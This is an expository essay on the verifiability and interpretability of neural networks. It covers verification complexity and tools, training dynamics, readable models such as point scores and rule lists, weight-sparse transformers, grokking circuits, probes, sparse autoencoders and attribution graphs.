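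They also proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A problem of this kind has solutions that are easy to check but may be very hard to find, and a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

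1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can thus express "a or b or c", and 1 − a expresses "not a". By adding up many such terms, we can build a network whose output reaches a certain value only if some choice of inputs satisfies a long list of conditions at once. (A few extra neurons prevent the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1.) A program that could quickly tell whether any network's output ever reaches a given value could therefore quickly solve all these puzzles, which nobody knows how to do.

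People sometimes confuse this result with Rice's theorem, which Kroll and colleagues cite as a fundamental limit on testing. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given nontrivial property. This is because programs can run forever. Suppose we had a perfect test for whether a program ever prints "hello". To find out whether some other program ever finishes, we could write a new program that runs the other one silently and then prints "hello", and apply the test to the new program. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will finish.

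This argument doesn't apply to an ordinary ReLU network, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps. Checking all the combinations always gives the right answer, and the only obstacle is the time it takes. So a trained network is easier to verify in principle than hand-written code in general, but in practice the code is usually easier, because people write it with a structure that proofs can follow. Both results also concern the hardest cases, so they don't settle whether someone can verify a particular network or program.

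### What verifiers can handle

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains why general-purpose solvers do badly on neural networks: they treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases and may end up trying every combination. Katz and colleagues devised Reluplex, an algorithm that puts off these choices for as long as possible and often avoids most of them. They tried it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other things, they proved that the networks they checked will always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away, which no amount of test flying could establish. But these networks have only about 13,000 weights each, and K2-Horizon's largest model has about 29 million times as many.

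Newer tools first calculate the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose we change a sign in the small network above, so that its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the claim. The tool then splits the problem at x = 0. On each side one of the terms is always 0, so the output can't exceed 1, which proves the claim. These tools save time by splitting only where the ranges are too loose, and by calculating tighter ranges than the ones in this example.

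Researchers compare such tools at an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven teams entered in 2026, and α,β-CROWN, which combines ranges and splitting in this way, won (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The problems included the aircraft networks and VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. So the tools no longer work only on tiny networks, though a set of problems can take hours of computing.

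Proofs about large networks can seem to establish more than they do. A typical proof shows that a classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs from a certain photograph by no more than a tiny amount in each pixel. This covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like the same photograph, and programmers can't use the proof to predict how the classifier will label a different one.

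The competition's rules also show that a verifier is itself a program that people have to check. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, and the organisers generally don't know the right answers beforehand. Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. In earlier years the organisers allowed for rounding when they checked counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they stopped letting counterexamples that depend on this tolerance overrule a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases may still depend on the details of the arithmetic.

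Ladner and colleagues call the verification of neural networks an open problem. For language models, faster tools would solve only part of it, because a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody knows how to write "gives sound medical advice" as a set of inequalities. De Millo and colleagues raised this problem of informal requirements long ago, but it is much more serious for language models because people use them for tasks they have never managed to specify.

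### Following the course of training

Programmers can record every weight after every update, so they can know what happened in training as exactly as they like. Stein and Raidl ask why they still don't understand it. They treat training as a dynamical system, a mathematical description of how something changes over time. The weights are the system's state, the update rule is its law of motion, and the training data are its environment. Meteorologists study the atmosphere in the same way, but they can't measure its state exactly or be sure of their equations, whereas machine-learning researchers can do both. Stein and Raidl say these researchers still lack pragmatic understanding, the ability to tell roughly what will happen without running the calculation, and to steer it. They argue that this is because training is sensitive to the initial weights and to the data. Feedback, their third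 source of opacity, causes a different problem by leaving researchers dependent on statistical inference.

A small change in the distribution from which programmers draw a network's initial weights can have large effects. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by He and colleagues (2015) in which a network failed to learn with one distribution but learned with another of the same type. Stein and Raidl conclude that choosing the distribution is often guesswork.

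But He and colleagues did not guess. Suppose a neuron has n inputs, and the programmer draws each weight with an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of v. A ReLU discards the negative half of the values it receives, so on average the variance of the signals changes by a factor of

nv/2

from one layer to the next. If v is 1/n, the variance halves at every layer, and after 30 layers only about a billionth of it is left. If v is 2/n, it stays the same. He and colleagues chose 2/n for this reason, and their 30-layer network learned, while one with the older rule got nowhere. So an experiment that illustrates how sensitive training is also shows that a few lines of algebra can make the sensitivity predictable. For most other settings, such as the K2 Team's learning rate, developers still rely heavily on trial and extrapolation.

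Each correction depends on all the weights and also changes them, and this feedback makes it very hard to find a formula for the course of training in realistic networks. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalise from the results, so they face the usual problems of statistics. Stein and Raidl cite Herrmann and colleagues (2024), who complain that experimenters in machine learning often favour the result they hope for, leave important concepts vague, and use statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold. Some published results have not been reproducible. Programmers thus have to draw inferences from samples about the training process, even though they wrote it themselves and can watch all of it.

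What a model learns also depends on which examples the data contain and in what order they appear. Bengio and colleagues (2009) taught a network to recognise shapes by starting with easy ones, such as squares and circles, and moving on to more varied rectangles and ellipses. Its final performance depended on when they switched. Stein and Raidl cite Koh and Liang, who changed one training image so slightly that nobody could see the difference. After retraining, the model gave a different answer for 16 of 30 test images.

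This example is less mysterious given that the 30 images all showed the same dog and that Koh and Liang retrained only the last layer of the network, a simple model much like the spam filter. They also calculated the change, using influence functions. Nobody could have foreseen its effect by looking at the image, but someone with the model and the right formula could work it out.

### A possible theory of training

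Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because a system without these three properties would no longer learn in the same way. They suspect that trying to reduce opacity, other than by building interpretable systems from the start, could be a "pipe dream". The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody can remove the collisions between the molecules of a gas or predict where one molecule will be in a minute, yet physicists predict the pressure of the gas very well. Stein and Raidl leave room for something similar when they suggest that researchers look for the right level of detail at which to describe training.

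Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is already emerging. In their view, the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can measure everything in a network and repeat any experiment. They expect a "learning mechanics" that would describe training roughly as mechanics describes moving bodies. Their evidence comes from simplified networks with exact solutions, limits such as infinitely wide layers, simple laws that hold across many experiments, methods for separating the effects of different hyperparameters, and patterns that recur in very different models.

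The simplest of the solvable networks has two weights, u and v, one after the other, so that its output is uv times its input. Suppose the right output equals the input, so training should bring the product s = uv to 1. There is feedback, because the correction to u depends on v and the correction to v depends on u. If both weights start at the same small positive value, the loss is half the squared error and the steps are small, the product follows the equation

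ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

where t is the number of updates times the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve, and s reaches one half at

t = ½ ln((1 − s₀)/s₀)

where s₀ is its starting value. If s₀ is 0.01, the product is still only 0.07 at t = 1, passes one half at 2.3 and reaches 0.97 at 4. Someone watching the loss would see almost nothing happen and then a sudden improvement, as researchers often do with real networks. If s₀ is a hundred times smaller, the wait is twice as long. So feedback and dependence on the starting point don't by themselves make training impossible to predict, although real networks are far more complicated than this one.

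The two sides sometimes cite the same facts. Suppose a loss curves upward along some direction with sharpness h, meaning the slope grows by h for each unit of distance from the bottom. Each update with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last, and training should diverge. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that the sharpness of real networks tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. Stein and Raidl list this "edge of stability" among the surprises that show how little anyone understands training. Simon and colleagues, who include Cohen, list it among the simple laws of the coming theory. Both descriptions are fair, since a regularity can be reliable for years before anyone explains it.

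Simon and colleagues admit that understanding is still primitive and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. The theory they envision would mostly predict averages and totals, such as the loss, and they say it should not try to describe everything. This second limit matters more to programmers who want to know what their model has learned.

Models with the same average performance can perform differently on new kinds of input. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of an image classifier, changing only the random draws. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. Models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina showed similar differences when the images came from a type of camera absent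 from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the training data and the usual tests do not determine which of many functions the programmer will get.

This can happen in a version of the spam filter whose two words are "prize" and "winner", if every training message contains either both words or neither. The two weights then always receive the same correction, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Suppose one run starts with 0.3 for "prize" and −0.2 for "winner", and another starts with the two values swapped. If training brings the sum of the weights to 2, the first run ends with 1.25 and 0.75, and the second with 0.75 and 1.25. Both filters give a probability of 0.88 to any message with both words, so no test on similar mail can distinguish them. But a message that contains only "winner" gets 0.68 from the first filter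 and 0.78 from the second.

Anyone who prints the two weights will see the difference at once, even though testing missed it. In a model with 379 billion weights, the difference would still be in the file, but a programmer would have to know where to look and what the numbers meant.

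## Learned models simple enough to read

Some learned models are so small that a programmer can see at once where to look and what the numbers mean. They are a good test of the idea that statistics screens programmers off from their algorithms, because they come from a statistical procedure, as language models do. If people can read them, then estimating a function from data doesn't by itself make it opaque.

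### Point scores and short trees

A scoring system is a linear model like the spam filter, but with few terms and whole-number weights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), gives one that estimates whether a released offender will be arrested within three years. The offender gets a point for each of four facts, such as having at least two prior arrests or being between 18 and 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. A score of 0 means a risk of 26.9 per cent, 1 means 50 per cent and 4 means 95.3 per cent. Anyone can recalculate these figures by subtracting 1 from the score and applying the sigmoid. Five yes-or-no facts allow at most 32 kinds of offender, so a reader could list the risk for every kind in a few minutes.

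A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Rudin's main example is a rule list, a simple kind of tree. This is the whole model:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
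- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS chose it from records in Broward County, Florida, by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

When λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try one by one, but it can rule out large groups of them at once, and it found the best list in under a minute.

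One person can read this whole list, work out what it predicts for anybody and see what deleting a rule would change. The only reason the range is 21 to 23 rather than 22 to 25 is that the program found a lower total that way. But people can still know the list directly by reading it, as they can the two-word spam filter.

### Rudin's case and the dispute over accuracy

Rudin wants organisations to use readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment. The usual alternative is to train a complicated model and then fit a simpler one to explain it. Rudin points out that if the simpler model matched the complicated one everywhere, nobody would need the complicated one. The explanation must therefore be wrong about the original model in some cases, and if the two agree 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten.

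Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may rely on different inputs from the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that American courts use. Race helped to predict the scores, and ProPublica alleged that they depended on it. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

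Simple models are also easier to use correctly. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks get 1 per cent of the entries wrong, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake. If each form had only five entries, about 5 per cent would contain a mistake.

Researchers disagree about whether simple models must predict less well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) counted the conflict between simplicity and accuracy among the main lessons of machine learning. Rudin calls it a myth that the two must conflict, at least where the data form a table with meaningful columns. The rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS in Broward County. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent, and interpretable results helped the team correct the data. In a 2018 contest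 on credit scoring, readable models did as well as black boxes. Rudin returned to Breiman's argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) and still holds that simplicity and accuracy are compatible.

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, so matching it doesn't show that a short list can match a neural network. The grid and the credit contest are better evidence, but they also used data in tables. Nobody has found a point score that can translate a letter or write a program. Rudin's proposed law allows for this, since it would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only if an equally accurate readable model exists.

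### Concept bottlenecks

Images have no meaningful columns, since a single pixel tells a doctor nothing. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a compromise, in which a model has the form

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x might be an X-ray of a knee. The neural network g scores it for concepts that doctors use, such as bone spurs, and f predicts the severity of arthritis, ŷ, from those scores alone. If f is a short formula, a doctor can read how each concept affects the result. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can also correct that score and recalculate ŷ. These models made about as few errors as ordinary networks on the tasks in the paper. However, *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) notes that somebody has to label the training images with the concepts as well as the final answers.

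The doctor can read f but not g. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined which parts of the input affected the concept scores and found that those parts didn't correspond to anything meaningful. A score labeled "bone spurs" may therefore depend on something else in the image that usually appears with bone spurs. The programmer chose the label but still has to investigate what the score responds to.

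### Three readable formulas for one café

Suppose a café has only ever sold coffee together with a biscuit, at £2 for the pair. Let a be the number of coffees in an order, b the number of biscuits and y the bill in pounds. Three formulas fit every past order perfectly:

y = 2a

y = 2b

y = a + b

The first formula charges £2 for a coffee and nothing for a biscuit. The second charges nothing for a coffee and £2 for a biscuit, and the third charges £1 for each. For an order of three coffees and one biscuit, the formulas predict bills of £6, £2 and £4, and no number of past receipts could show which is right.

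A training program will still choose one. If it penalises the squares of the weights, it will choose a + b, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². If it penalises the number of terms, as CORELS penalises the number of rules, it will reject a + b, but the penalty will not distinguish between the other two. The choice depends on the programmer's penalty and perhaps on a random draw, but not on the café's prices.

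This case resembles that of the two spam filters that had learned from "prize" and "winner", where printing the weights revealed a difference that testing had missed. Reading reveals less here, because it shows which formula the program learned but not whether the café charges that way.

### The Rashomon set

Real predictors are seldom exactly equal, but many models can be nearly as good as the best one. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The Rashomon set contains all the models of some kind, F, that come close to the best of them, f*:

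{f in F : R(f) ≤ (1 + ε) R(f*)}

R is the empirical risk, sometimes with a penalty for model size, and ε is the tolerance. If ε is 0.05, the set contains every model whose risk is at most 5 per cent above the lowest. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents a method for finding all the small trees in this set for real data. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method that lists them from best to worst.

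Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, cites an experiment in which the economists Mullainathan and Spiess fitted the lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to 0, to random subsets of the American Housing Survey. The predictions were equally good every time, but the lasso selected a very different set of variables from each subset. Someone who read only one of these models might have concluded that its variables were the ones that mattered.

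Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to argue for readable models. If many models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple. This is plausible, and it would explain why simple models often do well on tabular data. But the more models fit equally well, the less reason there is to treat any one of them as an account of how the world works. Rudin doesn't claim otherwise, and distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the world.

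People easily mistake a model's prediction for an explanation. Malik retells Breiman's story about a decision tree that predicted delays in Colorado's criminal courts. One branch separated District N, where cases took longer. After the presentation, Breiman heard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had read the tree correctly, but it would have looked the same if cases took longer because the district had fewer staff or harder cases.

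A reader who knows the subject can sometimes catch a misleading rule in a readable model. In the 1990s, researchers trained such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors realised that hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home could have killed them. Because the model was readable, people who knew how hospitals worked could see the rule, but they had to supply the explanation themselves.

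Someone who reads a small model can know exactly what function it computes. They need to know how people collected the data, or what training on different data would have produced, to explain why the data led to that function. They also need real-world evidence to learn whether its predictions hold. For example, the Broward County list predicts recorded arrests, but nobody can tell from reading it whether it will still work after the police change their patrols.

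### Language models with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models that people can read. Most current language models are transformers. Some layers of a transformer contain ordinary neurons, which process each token separately, and others contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

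In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues changed the training program so that after each update it kept only the largest weights in each table and set the others to 0. The program gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

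They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, an automated search removed as many parts of the model as it could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, a probability of roughly 0.86 for the right token. It froze each removed part at its average activation. The remaining parts form a circuit, and its size is the number of nonzero weights connecting them. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

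One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. If the copied number is positive, the model closes with a double mark, and if it is negative, with a single one.

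Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far to determine whether a list is inside another list and so needs two closing brackets. By reading this circuit, as a programmer can read ordinary code, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close one bracket instead of two. The model made that mistake when they tested it, and so did dense models of similar ability.

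The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of one researcher's time. They also doubt they could have traced the bracket circuit without examples of the task, since its parts have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but also makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, reports that this is still difficult. K2-Horizon's largest model has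 thousands of times as many nonzero weights.

### Reading the sparse models more closely

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activations instead of weights. Each neuron layer of their small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active for any token. To measure legibility, they had a language model describe what a neuron responds to, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 60.5 per cent for those of a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

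Individual weights are harder to describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when a weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". They removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and checked on new text whether this preserved most of its effect. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed their strictest test, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, a dense model. The rules can't express anything that depends on the meaning of a passage, so the true share may be higher. They also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

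*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but found that the circuits can misrepresent the model. One task used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her" because it refers to the first person. In all the sentences used to find the circuit, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could predict the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's.

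Drori ran the search 100 times with different random draws and kept the 77 circuits that did well enough. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right word, although the full model was right 81 per cent of the time. They had relied on the second name, but the model could not have been relying on that alone. These faulty circuits looked readable, and only tests on new sentences showed that they were wrong. Drori blames the search rather than sparse training, and suspects that freezing the removed parts at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits than setting them to 0. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, likewise argue that preserving a model's behaviour doesn't single out one circuit.

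## What interpretability research finds inside trained networks

Gao and colleagues got readable circuits partly by changing the training program. Most interpretability research, which tries to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings, studies networks that were not trained to be readable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of the field's aim, which compares the work to turning a compiled program back into source code. The comparison is optimistic, because a learned function never had source code and may contain nothing readable to recover, though at least one small network did.

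### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers that had learned to do it with the 113 numbers from 0 to 112, which give 113² = 12,769 possible sums. In the usual version of the experiment, which *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) repeats, the network trains on a random 30 per cent of the sums, about 3,830, and is tested on the other 8,939. It soon gets the training sums right and most of the others wrong, so it has evidently memorised the answers. Long afterwards, though nobody has changed anything, its accuracy on the test sums rises sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

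Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned by then. It places each number on a circle, as a clock face does. A number a becomes the angle ωa, where

ω = 2πk/113

and the frequency, k, is a whole number that fixes how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. To add two numbers, the network has to add two angles, and the wrapping takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The network holds only the sines and cosines of the angles, but two identities from school trigonometry give the sine and cosine of the sum:

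cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

The middle of the network carries out these multiplications. The last part then gives each possible answer, c, the score

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc)

In a network trained on modular addition, the right answer scores 1 at each frequency and every other answer scores less. At a frequency of 1, the two nearest wrong answers score only slightly less, at 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, between three and eight according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). At a frequency of 50, the same two answers score −0.94, so they fall far behind in the total. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives a simpler description, in which the network represents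 numbers as rotations and performs one after the other.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. The weights that turn numbers into activations consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and the neurons' activations fit the products of sines and cosines in the trigonometric identities. When Nanda and colleagues removed individual frequencies from the activations, the network failed without the key ones, but removing the others did little harm.

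A programmer could find out what the network answers by testing all 12,769 sums in a moment, but the formula shows how the network gets those answers and helps to explain the delay. Nanda and colleagues used it to measure how much of the trigonometric method was present at each point in training, and distinguished phases of memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The circuit forms gradually while the test score is still terrible. The score jumps only when the network removes the memorised answers, which had been masking the general method. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that the general method replaces memorisation because it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, and the training program penalises large ones. The test score gave no sign of the improvement before the jump, but someone who knew what to measure inside the network could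 have seen it coming, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) also points out.

It would be natural to conclude that networks add by trigonometry in this way, but *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that a similar network can learn a different algorithm if the programmer changes the hyperparameters. The original method became known as the Clock. In the alternative, the Pizza, the network begins by averaging the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint's horizontal coordinate is

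½(cos(ωa) + cos(ωb)) = cos(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b)/2)

and the vertical one has the same form, with a sine in the last factor. So the midpoint lies along the angle halfway between the two numbers, and doubling that angle gives the sum. But its distance from the centre depends on a − b. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and says hardly anything about the answer, and the network has to rely on its other frequencies. The Clock has no such weak spot.

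Both kinds of network can get every sum right, so a programmer cannot tell from the answers alone which algorithm her network uses. Even for a task this simple, an explanation of one network may not apply to another. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that the two methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm, so they may differ less than they appear to. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the same trigonometric identities in a quite different network, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

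### Probes and interventions

Nobody has such a formula for many of the things language models do, so researchers often start with the more modest question of whether a model contains information about a certain concept, and where.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher runs texts about cats through the model and averages the activations to get a direction, say (0.8, 0, 0.35). To check a new text, she multiplies each of its activations by the corresponding number in the direction and adds the results. If the new activations are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the total is 0.585, and the text is probably about cats. If they are (0, 0.9, 0.1), the total is only 0.035.

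In practice, researchers usually compare cat texts with other texts, or fit the numbers by logistic regression. A probe fitted by logistic regression works like the spam filter but takes activations as input instead of words, so it is also a learned function, though a small one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used sparse probes, which are limited to a few neurons, to test whether a concept is represented by a single dedicated neuron or spread over many. It found clear examples of both in language models.

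An accurate probe can still be misleading. A probe meant to detect cats may instead detect pets in general if the comparison texts didn't mention dogs. Even if it does detect cats, the model may not use that information. To find out, researchers intervene by switching some activations off, replacing them with activations from a run on another text, or adding a direction to them, and then check whether the output changes as expected.

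The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes the Jacobian Lens, or J-Lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It links patterns in the activations of Anthropic's model Claude to words, whether or not Claude goes on to write them. When Claude had to say how many legs a spider has, the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China", and Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Merely disturbing the network might well have made the four answers wrong, but it would be very unlikely to make them all correct for China.

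The researchers also suppressed these word-like patterns altogether. Claude still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, but it could no longer reason in several steps. Given a passage in Spanish, it continued in good Spanish but called the language French. Different abilities evidently depend on different parts of the network's activity. This would have been hard to learn from Claude's normal output, because the abilities always appear together there.

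### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher must already know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to produce a list of concepts without anyone naming them in advance.

The idea rests on a hypothesis called superposition: that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model needs to represent three concepts, only one of which is usually present. It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

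(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's activation now goes up for one concept and down for both of the others, so when it goes down, nobody can tell from that neuron alone which of the two is present. The two neurons' activations together still identify the concept. Interpretability researchers call a pattern inside a network a "feature" if they take it to stand for one concept, and here the three features are the directions rather than the neurons.

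An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. In this case the input, x, is a list of activations from the model under study. The autoencoder first calculates how strongly each of its features is active, fᵢ, with a ReLU that keeps most of them at 0. It then multiplies each fᵢ by that feature's direction, dᵢ, and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant and x̂ is the attempted copy of x. If every direction has length 1, a common form of the loss is

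‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. The programmer chooses the penalty's weight, λ.

The two-neuron example shows why the penalty is necessary. When only the second concept is present, an autoencoder can reproduce the activations exactly with one unit of the second feature. It can also do so with 0.5 units of the first, 1.5 of the second and 0.5 of the third, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty is λ for the first solution and 2.5λ for the second, so training favors the one that uses only the feature for the concept that is present.

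The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate how strongly concepts are present. For a single concept of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the feature's value. This is lowest when f = 1 − λ/2, so if λ is 0.2, the feature comes out at 0.9 instead of 1. A programmer who wants shorter descriptions therefore has to accept less accurate copies.

Once the autoencoder has learned its features, people or language models label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. By 2024 researchers were using this method on a commercial language model, with autoencoders that learned up to 34 million features. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, though the autoencoder had trained only on text. When the researchers turned a feature up or down, the model's behaviour usually changed in a way that fitted the label.

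According to Astral Codex Ten, much of the enthusiasm for features had faded by 2025. Researchers found that a feature they had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text that seemed unrelated to either. Different teams got different lists of features from the same model. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, features generally did no better than simpler methods. These are serious problems for using features as a list of the model's concepts, but features can still help researchers form hypotheses, provided they test those hypotheses on the model itself.

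### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

A list of features shows which concepts are present but not how the model gets from one to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to diagram those steps for a single prompt.

They began by building a replacement model. In place of the original model's neurons, it has features that receive the same input as a neuron layer and learn to imitate what that layer and later ones produce. The loss again combines an error with a penalty:

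Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖d‖a)

The first sum runs over the layers, where y is the output of the real neurons and ŷ is the imitation of it. The second runs over the features, where a is a feature's activation, ‖d‖ is the size of its outgoing weights and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly active one. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features, and it does less to make the training program understate strong ones.

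The researchers tried this on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fast commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. For the small model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts and was wrong on the rest. The test was hard because it included only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident.

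To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore patch the replacement. Wherever its output differs from the real neurons' output, they add the difference as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from. The patched version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The researchers forced this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way, but it lets them see how much of the calculation the features account for and how much comes from the error nodes.

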